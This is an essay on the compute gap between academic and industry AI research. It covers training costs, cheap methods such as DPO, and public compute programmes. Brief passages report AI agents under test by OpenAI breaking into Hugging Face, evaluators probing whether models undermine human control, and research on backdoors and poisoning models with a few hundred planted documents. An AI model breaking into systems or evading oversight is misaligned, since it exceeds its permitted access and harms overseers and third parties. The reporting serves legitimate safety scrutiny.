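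In this example, GPUs or an engineer alone would add five percentage points, but both together would add 35. Surveying people about which of the two mattered more would miss this combined effect, which is the main result. Other versions of the trial could also offer access to private data or a higher salary, and follow participants for several years to see whether they left.

The funder should invite researchers from all areas of AI, including those who use hardly any compute. If it accepted only people who had already proposed large projects, it would leave out those who gave up on such work years ago, whom a survey of current shortages is most likely to miss.

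## What can academics achieve with modest hardware?

A university group with four to eight GPUs can train a language model with about a billion parameters in a few weeks. It can have far more influence by improving a widely used method or adapting a model someone else has trained. But access to company models has become another expense, and AI has made theoretical work more crowded.

### Training a model on a few GPUs

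*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) tested the common belief that academics can't pre-train models. It began with an April 2024 survey of the hardware academics had, answered by 50 researchers from 35 institutions, about 60% of them PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days.

This survey appears to be the source of the earlier figures on academics' cloud budgets and satisfaction with their computing. The 66% who reported low satisfaction are only about 33 of 50 respondents, whom the team found by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

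Respondents complained about more than the number of GPUs. Some waited two or three days for a free machine, and 41% had no way to spread a job across several servers. Few rented hardware, because renting was much more expensive than buying. A machine with eight A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100, cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years.

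Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long such hardware would need to reproduce well-known models with their original settings. They timed a few training steps on random data and multiplied to get the time for the full run. The table shows some of the results in days. The RTX 3090 is a consumer chip, and ViT is a vision model.

| Model | Parameters | 8 RTX 3090s | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
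|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 325 million | 29 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| RoBERTa | 350 million | 170 | 100 | 50 | 23 |
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 30 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 177 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 1,250 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

RoBERTa has about a third as many parameters as Pythia-1B but takes more than five times as long to train, partly because it processes about seven times as much text. It needs only 2.5 times as much arithmetic, though, so software probably explains much of the remaining difference in time. FlashAttention, one of the main speed-ups, was not available for RoBERTa.

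Software made a large difference throughout. Training Pythia-1B on four A100s would take 41 days with default settings, compared with 18 days with optimizations. Some optimizations involve no trade-off, such as compiling the model into code that suits the GPU or replacing standard operations with faster handwritten ones. Others save memory but add work, such as recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them or dividing the model among the GPUs. These can still speed up training, because a GPU with more free memory can process more examples at once.

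The memory-saving techniques could be combined in up to 22 ways, and the best combination was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median. A group that picks a combination at random could therefore lose more time than it would by giving up half its GPUs.

The estimates may be too optimistic, however. According to the paper, Pythia-1B needs 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and an RTX 3090 has a top speed of about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP a second. Two of these chips would need at least

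1.9 × 10²¹ / (2 × 7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.36 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 157 days

but the paper gives 108 days. Either the operation count, the listed speed or the timing must be off. The 18 days on four A100s would also require the chips to run at about 98% of their top speed, which real training runs do not normally get close to. The comparisons between machines are probably more reliable than the exact number of days.

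The paper's title refers to a choice between four H100s, which cost $130,000 and would train Pythia-1B in eight days, and two RTX 3090s, which cost $4,000 and would take 108. If a machine lasts five years and never sits idle, the hardware cost of one run is

Cost per run = price of machine × days / 1,825

Each run costs about $570 on the H100s and $240 on the RTX 3090s, before electricity. But the RTX 3090s can complete only 16 runs in five years, compared with 228 on the H100s.

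A fair test of a new idea might need six runs, three with the change and three without, to check that any difference isn't luck. Those runs would take 48 days on the faster machine and 648 on the slower one, and few doctoral students can spend almost two years on one comparison.

### What has changed since 2024

Hardware performance per dollar has risen. If it grows 49% a year, the rate given by Epoch AI, the same budget will buy about 2.2 times as much computing power after two years. The 18-day run would then take about eight days.

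Some universities are also trying to share their GPUs more widely. Harvard's existing cluster gives priority to members of the Kempner Institute, but as of October 2026 the university was considering new GPUs for all of Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson.

However, the models that researchers want to study have grown much faster than academic budgets. The smaller version of Apertus, the Swiss universities' 2025 model, took about 380 times as much compute as Pythia-1B. A group that could barely afford to train a respectable small model in 2024 can train that model more easily now, but will learn less about current systems from it.

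### Results that needed little computing

A small group can properly test a method such as FlashAttention, which Dao, Fu and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published in 2022. Attention is the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others in the passage. A passage of 2,000 tokens has 4 million pairs, and the model repeats the step many times. Standard software wrote the whole table of comparisons to the GPU's main memory and read it back, which often took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table.

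The FlashAttention team timed training runs on eight A100 GPUs and did not depend on a company's trained model. Because FlashAttention computes the same result as ordinary attention, researchers also had less reason to worry that it would work only for small models. PyTorch's developers later released FlexAttention, which is meant to make other kinds of attention as fast.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) simplified part of post-training. Companies had been adapting language models to people's preferences in two steps. They first trained a separate reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scored highly, while keeping it close to the original model. This required training several models and generating new text throughout the reinforcement learning step.

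Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model could learn from the preferences directly. The best solution to the reinforcement learning problem has a known form, which gives the reward for an answer y as

r(y) = β log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the new model gives the answer, π₀(y) is the probability under the original model, and β controls how strongly training discourages drift. Z is very expensive to calculate. But it is the same for every answer to a given question, and a standard theory of choice assumes that people's preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards. So Z cancels, and the training objective for one pair of answers becomes

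Loss = −log σ(β log[π(a) / π₀(a)] − β log[π(b) / π₀(b)])

where a is the preferred answer, b is the rejected one and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The expression inside σ is then 0.5 × log 4 = log 2, so the model implies a two-thirds chance that a person would prefer the first answer. The chance was one half before training.

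Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the usual reinforcement learning method. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to the other method's 58% of the time. Four A100 GPUs are enough to apply DPO to a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

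All the researchers worked at Stanford, and one also worked at the non-profit CZ Biohub. They still relied on companies, using one of OpenAI's older models, 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, and GPT-4 as a judge. A Stanford research centre provided part of the compute.

*Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes wanting to give the researchers a standing ovation for the paper. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) supports the method in its training code, as Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* describes, and Meta used it in the post-training of Llama 3.

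The s1 project relied much more on company models. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model could answer harder questions if it first wrote out a longer chain of reasoning, but OpenAI did not publish its method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get a similar effect. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They discarded badly formatted questions and any that either of two smaller models could answer, and chose 1,000 of the rest, covering 50 subjects.

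Next, they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate the 1,000 examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU hours. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars. Finally, to make the model think longer, they used software that replaced its stop signal with the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work.

On a contest with 30 mathematics problems, the original Qwen model solved 8 and the newly trained one solved 15. Adding "Wait" raised this to 17, but the benefit levelled off when the researchers used it up to six times per answer. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6%, or about 13 problems, and the full version of o1 scored 74.4%, or about 22, well ahead of s1.

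The low price covers only the final stage of training. Olmo 3, a model the same size as Qwen's, cost about $2.75 million to train. The project would not have been possible on this budget without Alibaba's model and Google's reasoning. The project's researchers came from Stanford, the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and the company Contextual AI. Large developers already had stronger reasoning models and so had little reason to adopt the recipe, but it gave other researchers an open method to study.

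In 2026, Lourie and colleagues made forecasts from tiny models without needing a company's model. All 256 runs at the smallest size would have cost less than $400 at $1.50 an hour. It is too early to tell whether large developers will use the forecasting methods, although most of the team are affiliated with Meta.

The first three results came wholly or partly from Stanford, and Stefano Ermon co-wrote both the FlashAttention and DPO papers. The results are good evidence that an important experiment can be cheap, but a researcher at a less wealthy university may not have had the same chance, because Stanford also offers strong students, experienced colleagues and an audience.

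### Can research still do without much compute?

AI researchers argued publicly in 2026 about what academics can achieve with modest hardware. Mengdi Wang said that research without compute had become impossible. Yi Ma, Pasquale Minervini and Dimitris Papailiopoulos disagreed, and Minervini pointed to an award-winning paper whose experiments had run overnight on one GPU. John Thickstun agreed with Papailiopoulos but added that the minimum cost of doing research had risen.

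If Wang meant the claim literally, Minervini's example refutes it. But Wang could have meant that such research has become very hard to do well, and one prize-winning paper is little evidence against that. Thickstun's view fits the evidence best. One GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second can do about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 12 hours, enough to train 14 models with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens each. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would take about three and a half days. Researchers can still answer good questions with overnight experiments, but they can answer fewer questions about current models that way.

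Lists of successes can't settle the argument because they leave out the failures. Suppose ten projects with modest hardware become famous in a year. The success rate would be one in 1,000 if 10,000 groups tried and one in 5,000 if 50,000 did, but the list would look the same either way. The number of attempts is certainly large, and many never become papers. The machine learning conference ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 12,000 for 2025, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*.

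A useful comparison also needs the success rate of expensive projects, which fail too. The closest available figures are Chen and colleagues' shares of highly cited language processing papers: 14.5% for the fifth with the most computing power and 9.1% for the rest. Since the rest were four times as numerous, they still accounted for about

(0.8 × 9.1) / (0.8 × 9.1 + 0.2 × 14.5) ≈ 72%

of the highly cited papers. So anyone who looks for successful papers with less computing will find plenty of them, even though each such paper had a lower chance of success. These figures cover only published papers that described their hardware, and a paper outside the top fifth may still have used quite a lot of it.

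### The cost of using company models

A group that doesn't train large models may still have to pay for access to them. The cost of testing one is roughly

Cost = questions × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token

Reasoning models are more expensive to test than models that give short answers because they generate more tokens per answer. Researchers also often need many attempts at each question to get a reliable result. A test with 500 questions, 64 attempts per question and 10,000 tokens per attempt uses 320 million tokens, which costs $3,200 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Comparing five models would cost $16,000, more than renting a GPU for a year at $1.50 an hour.

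These fees can exceed the cost of training. The s1 team collected Gemini's reasoning for 59,029 questions. If each response had averaged 5,000 tokens at only $1 per million, the total would have been about $300, compared with roughly $10 for training at $1.50 per GPU-hour. The team also used Anthropic's Claude to grade answers and sort questions by subject.

Researchers can have problems with a company's model even when they can pay to use it. When Muennighoff and colleagues tried to test Gemini, its API kept returning errors, so they pasted the 30 contest problems into Google's website by hand and left out two larger tests, with 500 and 198 questions. A model on the group's own server would have avoided this problem.

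AI agents, which can write and run programs with little supervision, add another cost. Subscriptions for five students at $200 a month each would cost $12,000 a year, again about the price of renting one GPU. This could be good value for a group without engineers, because an agent can install software, look for the cause of a crash or try the 22 memory-saving combinations to find the fastest. A student might otherwise spend weeks on such work, or never discover that the training program could run twice as fast.

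But companies can use coding agents too, and faster programming doesn't relieve the shortage of GPUs. Suppose an experiment takes three days to program and four days to run at a university. A company with ten times the hardware also needs three days to program it, but only 0.4 days to run it. If agents cut the programming to half a day for both, the university's total falls from 7 days to 4.5, and the company's falls from 3.4 days to 0.9. The company goes from being about twice as fast as the university to five times as fast.

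| | University | Company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 7 days | 3.4 days | 2.1 |
| With agents | 4.5 days | 0.9 days | 5.0 |

In this example, the university works faster than before but falls further behind the company. Agents would help both about equally on projects that are mostly programming and need little GPU time. They could narrow the gap if the company already had engineers and the university did not. Small groups therefore have the most to gain from agents in work where engineering takes longer than training.

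### Is theory still a low-cost refuge?

Proving a theorem doesn't require training a model, so theory has long seemed a natural choice for researchers without GPUs. But AI systems can now prove major theorems, so theorists face a different kind of competition. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, said in a policy statement for its 2027 meeting that AI had made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems. An author can now do this without understanding the problem or knowing why it matters.

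The theory conference STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules, and limited each author to five. STOC nevertheless lists 1,665 papers, about twice as many as before. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences.

If STOC accepts the same number of papers as before, the average submission will be about half as likely to get in. If three of the committee's 99 members had to read each paper, the reviewing load would also rise from about 24 papers per member to 50. The submission count doesn't show how many authors used AI or how good their papers are, but such a sudden increase after two stable years is hard to explain without AI.

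AI may also make theory more expensive. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and an attempt costs $20. Ten attempts cost $200 and succeed about 10% of the time, while 300 attempts cost $6,000 and succeed about 95% of the time. Even $6,000 is far less than the cost of training a large model, but theorists used to need little more than pen and paper, so richer groups would gain an advantage they did not have before. More attempts will not help if the system lacks an idea that the proof requires, so a theorist who supplies that idea could do more with $200 than a richer group without it could do with $6,000.

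The new rules are meant to reward that kind of understanding. STOC requires human authors, who must disclose any substantial use of AI and submit a 20- to 30-minute video about their work. An author must appear in the video and present it in person. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, supports holding authors responsible but warns of side effects. The five-paper limit could hurt students whose supervisors publish a lot, and the video could disadvantage non-native English speakers. Some of the researchers with the least money may therefore find the rules hardest to satisfy.

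STOC covers the whole theory of computing, so its figures don't measure how much AI has affected deep learning theory. A researcher in that field can still work without a GPU, and a good explanation of why large models behave as they do would be as valuable as ever. Proving a known conjecture is now a riskier plan for a doctoral student, because someone with an AI system may prove it first.

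## Who examines the largest models if academics cannot build them?

A university group can improve a method that every AI company uses but still be unable to check what a company's largest model does. If the companies that build these models also do most of the testing, the compute divide matters to everyone who relies on those tests.

### Why outside scrutiny might matter

Companies have good reasons to look for faults in their own models, since a more reliable model is worth more. They can also watch how their models behave with millions of users, which academics can't. But Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that the companies' incentives are strong enough. Customers and regulators often can't judge the risks, so careful testing may not win a company any business. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read online, fall mostly on people other than the developer. A company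 that spends months on testing may also lose the market to a faster rival.

Academics, especially those with tenure, have less to lose from publishing unwelcome findings. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others on the risks of large language models. One of its authors worked at Google and reportedly lost their job over it. This is a good argument for independence but has little bearing on compute, because the paper was a critique that did not require training a large model.

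Some abilities seem to appear only in large models, and some faults, such as toxic language and stereotyping, can get worse as models grow. Researchers disagree about how suddenly these changes happen, but a group that can only study small models could miss them. The group needs access to a large model to detect its faults. To explain them, it may have to train several large models that differ in a single respect, which few organisations can afford.

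If only companies can build leading models, they also decide which ones exist, and the public may have no alternative where its interests differ from theirs. In drug research, governments and nonprofits have paid for about half of the work in recent decades, yet diseases that mainly affect poorer countries still get too little attention. Public money makes up a much smaller share of AI spending.

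### Do companies share less of their work?

Outsiders can check a new model more easily if its developers publish the code. Besiroglu and colleagues took a random sample of 565 papers from the NeurIPS conference and found 94 that presented a new model. Of these, 69 (73%) had public code. Papers with a larger share of industry authors were less likely to have it. After adjusting for the year and the number of authors, the odds of code release for an all-industry paper were about 22% of the odds for an all-academic one.

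That does not mean that companies released code 22% as often. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

About 81.4% of all-academic teams released their code, which gives odds of 0.814 / 0.186 ≈ 4.38. Multiplying by 0.219, the unrounded ratio, gives odds of 0.96 for an all-industry paper. Converted back, the probability is

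0.96 / (1 + 0.96) ≈ 49%

The estimate implies that about half of all-industry papers came with code. The drop from 81% to 49% is 32 percentage points, or about 40% in relative terms, although Besiroglu and colleagues write in one passage that industry teams were about 32% less likely to release their code.

With only 94 papers, the estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 90% for the odds ratio. If the academic rate is correct, the industry rate could be from 19% to 80%, and 80% would be almost the same as the academic rate. On average, only 27% of a paper's authors worked in industry, so the figure for all-industry papers probably depends a lot on mixed teams. The odds of release in 2021 were also about eight times those in the baseline year, a larger difference than that between sectors.

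Code is also of limited use for checking the largest models. Without the trained parameters, an outsider would have to repeat the training, which can cost millions of dollars. Besiroglu and colleagues did not measure how often developers released the parameters.

### Is this just a normal division of labour?

In many fields, universities do most of the basic research while companies develop products, and few people think every university should be able to build what a company builds. AI companies also give academics free software, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and trained models that anyone can download. These companies have their own reasons to publish, such as attracting staff and investors or preventing a competitor from patenting an idea.

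Researchers can do much useful testing of a system they could not build, as long as they have access to it. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, documented racial and gender biases in commercial face recognition systems by giving them photographs and checking the answers.

However, basic and applied research are hard to separate in AI. The political scientist Donald Stokes classified research by whether it is meant to advance fundamental understanding and whether it is meant for practical use. He called the combination "Pasteur's quadrant", after Louis Pasteur, whose work on microbes had both aims. Much of AI research belongs there. Google's transformer, for example, was an advance in basic research that companies put into products almost immediately. If the same experiments serve both purposes, a company that chooses experiments for its products also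 influences which basic questions get answered.

The transformer is a weaker example of this than it seems, at least in terms of compute. "Attention Is All You Need" reports that the largest version was trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs, which a well-equipped university group could have done. Academics also influence companies, as Meta's use of Stanford's DPO method shows. The argument is stronger for questions that only a huge training run can answer, such as how a model's abilities change with 100 times the compute. A company that learns the answer can keep it private.

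### Building, inspecting and querying

How much compute an academic needs depends on what they want to find out.

| Task | What the researcher needs | Compute | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a large model | Data, engineers and control over training | Thousands of GPUs for months | Cost |
| Inspect its internals | The trained parameters | Usually one or a few GPU servers | Companies keep many leading models' parameters private |
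| Query it | An account with the company, or a downloaded copy | Little, if the company runs the model | Fees and the company's terms |

Building a model is the most reliable way to study how training shapes its behaviour. A researcher could, for instance, remove all medical text from the training data, train the model again and see which questions it can no longer answer. For a large model, each test costs as much as the original training run.

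Inspecting a model costs far less than building one. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes and fits easily on a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes and would need four such servers. Some methods cost more because they involve training a second model on the first one's internal calculations. Still, a rich university can afford to inspect very large models if it can get the parameters.

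Open-weight models also let outsiders examine them without the developer's permission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without involving the Chinese companies that made them, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

Querying a company's model requires the least hardware, but the researcher has to trust that the company hasn't altered the answers. In 2026, Anthropic said it would secretly degrade the performance of its Claude Fable 5 model for people who used it for frontier AI development. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that the company then reversed the policy. The policy was aimed at people training competing models, but an academic studying how to train language models might have been hard to distinguish from them.

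Some important evidence can be found only in how a company develops and uses its models internally. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught such incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. Models can be dangerous while a company is still using them internally, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors them. A university could not study this risk without access to the company's systems and records, however many GPUs it had.

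### Who gets inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR what *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Although Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information from their reports, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that it cannot veto their conclusions.

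Redactions can still remove much of the evidence from an outside assessment. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions, so readers know what it concluded but can't check much of the reasoning. Other researchers can't build on the missing evidence either, so this kind of assessment doesn't replace open research.

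OpenAI began its own pilot in November with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names these as Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems the company's own tests may have missed. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice if a model tried.

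OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but also thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research, for example, can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

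Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce can tell the public which requests it refused. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

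AI companies and outside evaluators have disagreed over publication from the start. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Evaluators also have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. METR takes no payment for its assessments but depends on companies for access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships influenced the assessment's design. A tenured professor who studies an open-weight model doesn't need a company's goodwill, but sees much less than an evaluator with company access.

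Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. None of the seven organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI have named as current or possible evaluators is a university. A shortage of compute is unlikely to be the reason, since OpenAI pays Transluce's computing costs and provides compute for Apollo Research. Working conditions probably matter more, because a team has to spend weeks or months inside a company without knowing how much it can publish. That suits permanent staff better than doctoral students, who need papers.

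These arrangements could still change. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share alone would be $200 million a year, about 20 times the Kempner Institute's computing budget.

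### What university researchers get

Universities have also had some special access, in their case to study how people use Claude. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* (2026) describes how the company let a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR design their own studies in spring 2026. The studies covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that more than half involved tasks with serious consequences, such as legal or financial questions, and that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations.

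The researchers could publish results that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse its models. But the researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered those questions for each conversation, and the researchers received the resulting categories and percentages.

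Outsiders cannot read the conversations, which protects users but makes mistakes hard to find. If Claude misunderstands a question, it may put thousands of conversations in the wrong category. Anthropic's staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups had to test theirs on a public collection of conversations instead, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on the private conversations.

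Besiroglu and colleagues recommended "structured access", in which a company lets approved researchers use a model under controlled conditions without handing it over. They also warned that these schemes could reinforce existing inequalities among researchers. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B both had such programmes for academics. Anthropic's choice of Stanford and Oxford for its pilot does little to ease the worry about inequality, although the company has since published the aggregate data and invited other researchers to register their interest. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not decided whether it can expand it.

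Even with a much larger programme of this kind, academics would learn about a model's users rather than its internals or training. To study those independently, they need open models or enough compute to train their own.

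## Has publicly funded compute brought academics back to large-scale work?

Several governments now give researchers free computing time on large machines. If a lack of compute keeps academics away from large-scale work, those who receive more compute should do more of that work, and a few groups have. But the average share of the American or British programme is only about four or five GPUs, roughly what a typical academic already has, so the programmes have barely tested whether a lack of compute is the obstacle.

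### The American programme

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot matches researchers with existing public supercomputers and with company donations, including cloud time and credits for commercial models. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) counts 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners.

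By April 2025, the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). By September 2026, it had reached about 900 research teams and educators (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). That month, NSF announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with $35 million over five years.

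The centre will run a web portal, train users and coordinate the partners, but NSF does not fund it to buy or operate the hardware researchers use. A government task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the whole resource, according to the American Institute of Physics. That figure isn't directly comparable with NSF's funding for the centre, since other budgets pay for the machines.

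The machines are modest by industry standards. In 2024, CSET estimated that the pilot's computers had the combined speed of about 5,000 H100s, but nearly 90% of that came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to retire that October. With every chip running at full speed, the time set aside for AI projects would have provided at most about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Swiss universities used about twice as much to train Apertus alone.

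Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, list the hardware available in January 2026. The federally supported machines had 1,360 H100s and closely related Grace Hopper chips, only slightly more than the number of GPUs in Harvard's Kempner cluster. The pilot has added about 360 teams a year. If it had all of these chips to itself and divided them equally, each team would get

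1,360 / 360 ≈ 3.8 chips for a year

This leaves out older GPUs and company donations. For example, one cloud company promised a million H100 hours, according to Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That equals about 114 chips running for a year. However, NAIRR shares the federal machines with other users, and Dahan and colleagues list the Amazon, Google and Nvidia cloud offers as "on pause".

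Some projects get far more compute than others. The largest awards have involved companies or the Department of Energy, and Antypas suggests that researchers may need to form consortia for work at the largest scales. The projects NSF highlights include removing hidden backdoors from models, testing compressed language models, training image-and-language models for farming, and tracking wildfires with drones. Some of this is research on large models, but much of it applies AI to other fields.

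The application process may also favour people who already do large-scale work. Reviewers look for projects that can start immediately and make progress soon, and researchers must use their allocation within 12 months. One common mistake, according to Dahan and colleagues, is failing to show that the team has worked at a similar scale before. A group that gave up large-scale training years ago for lack of GPUs would find this hard to show. The pilot now offers small start-up allocations of up to three months, which help, but a successful test on a few GPUs doesn't prove that a team can manage several hundred.

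### The British programme

Britain built new machines for its AI Research Resource (AIRR). The main one, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million, according to the university's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Grace Hopper chips in Isambard-AI and 1,024 Intel GPUs in Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge. Cambridge now offers a machine called Zenith instead of Dawn, according to the government's *AI Research Resource*.

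Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects in its first year, an average of about five chips per project. Again, allocations varied widely between projects. The table shows what several access routes have offered, and how many such allocations would equal the 246 million chip-hours of Grok 4's training run. It treats all the chips as equally fast, although Dawn's Intel GPUs differ from H100s.

| UK route | GPU hours | Time limit | GPUs running nonstop | Allocations needed for Grok 4's run |
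|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for newcomers | up to 10,000 | 3 months | 5 | 24,600 |
| Innovator | up to 150,000 | 6 months | 34 | 1,640 |
| AI for Science | up to 1,000,000 | 6 months | 228 | 246 |

The Gateway route gives a group three months' use of about as many GPUs as a typical academic has. This is still useful to a group with no GPUs or much slower ones. But UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the call from Britain's main research funder, offers no money with the GPU hours, so a group that also lacks an engineer has to find one elsewhere.

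By contrast, the AI for Science route, which Startup Networks advertised, offered up to a million GPU hours. That is about 70% of what it took to train Olmo 3, so a team that won the maximum could train a serious model from scratch. However, the call was aimed at fields such as materials science, nuclear fusion and medicine, and research into how language models learn may not have fitted it.

Training Grok 4 on all of Isambard-AI would take about five years. The training run cost an estimated $490 million, more than the machine's purchase price.

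### What the British evaluation found

The government paid London Economics, a consultancy, about £265,000 to evaluate the first stage of AIRR. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the work was meant to establish whether the programme had improved access to compute and led to more scientific output, a more skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI. The contract ran from February 2025 to March 2026. Isambard-AI's full system opened midway through that period, so the evaluators had less than a year of full operation to study.

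Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that universities were the resource's heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The vast majority of users who answered a survey said the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. About two fifths of users said the resource had led to new innovations, products or services.

These answers suggest that users found the machines useful, but they don't show that anyone moved to larger-scale work. A biologist who ran an existing model on more images, for example, could truthfully report an innovation. Users also can't be sure what they would have done without the programme, and they have a reason to speak well of a free service they want to keep.

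A companion report put the economic return on Britain's public AI compute at £6 for every £1 spent. An earlier study, London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer*, put the return at £8.30. Such figures may help a finance ministry decide whether to buy another supercomputer, but they are of little use for assessing the compute divide, because a discovery that leads to a profitable drug counts the same whether it took four GPUs or 4,000.

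A team led by Pontus Stenetorp at University College London used Isambard-AI to train language models that support Welsh, Cornish and other languages that large developers often neglect. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, said that training a large language model from scratch wasn't possible in the UK before, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. That may well be true of most British academics, but it can't be true of companies, since Google DeepMind is based in London.

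Another project tested how easily someone could sabotage a language model by planting documents in its training data. Sabotaging a model took only a few hundred documents, far fewer than the researchers expected. The test required control over training, but it is only partly an example of academics returning to such work, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the project with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

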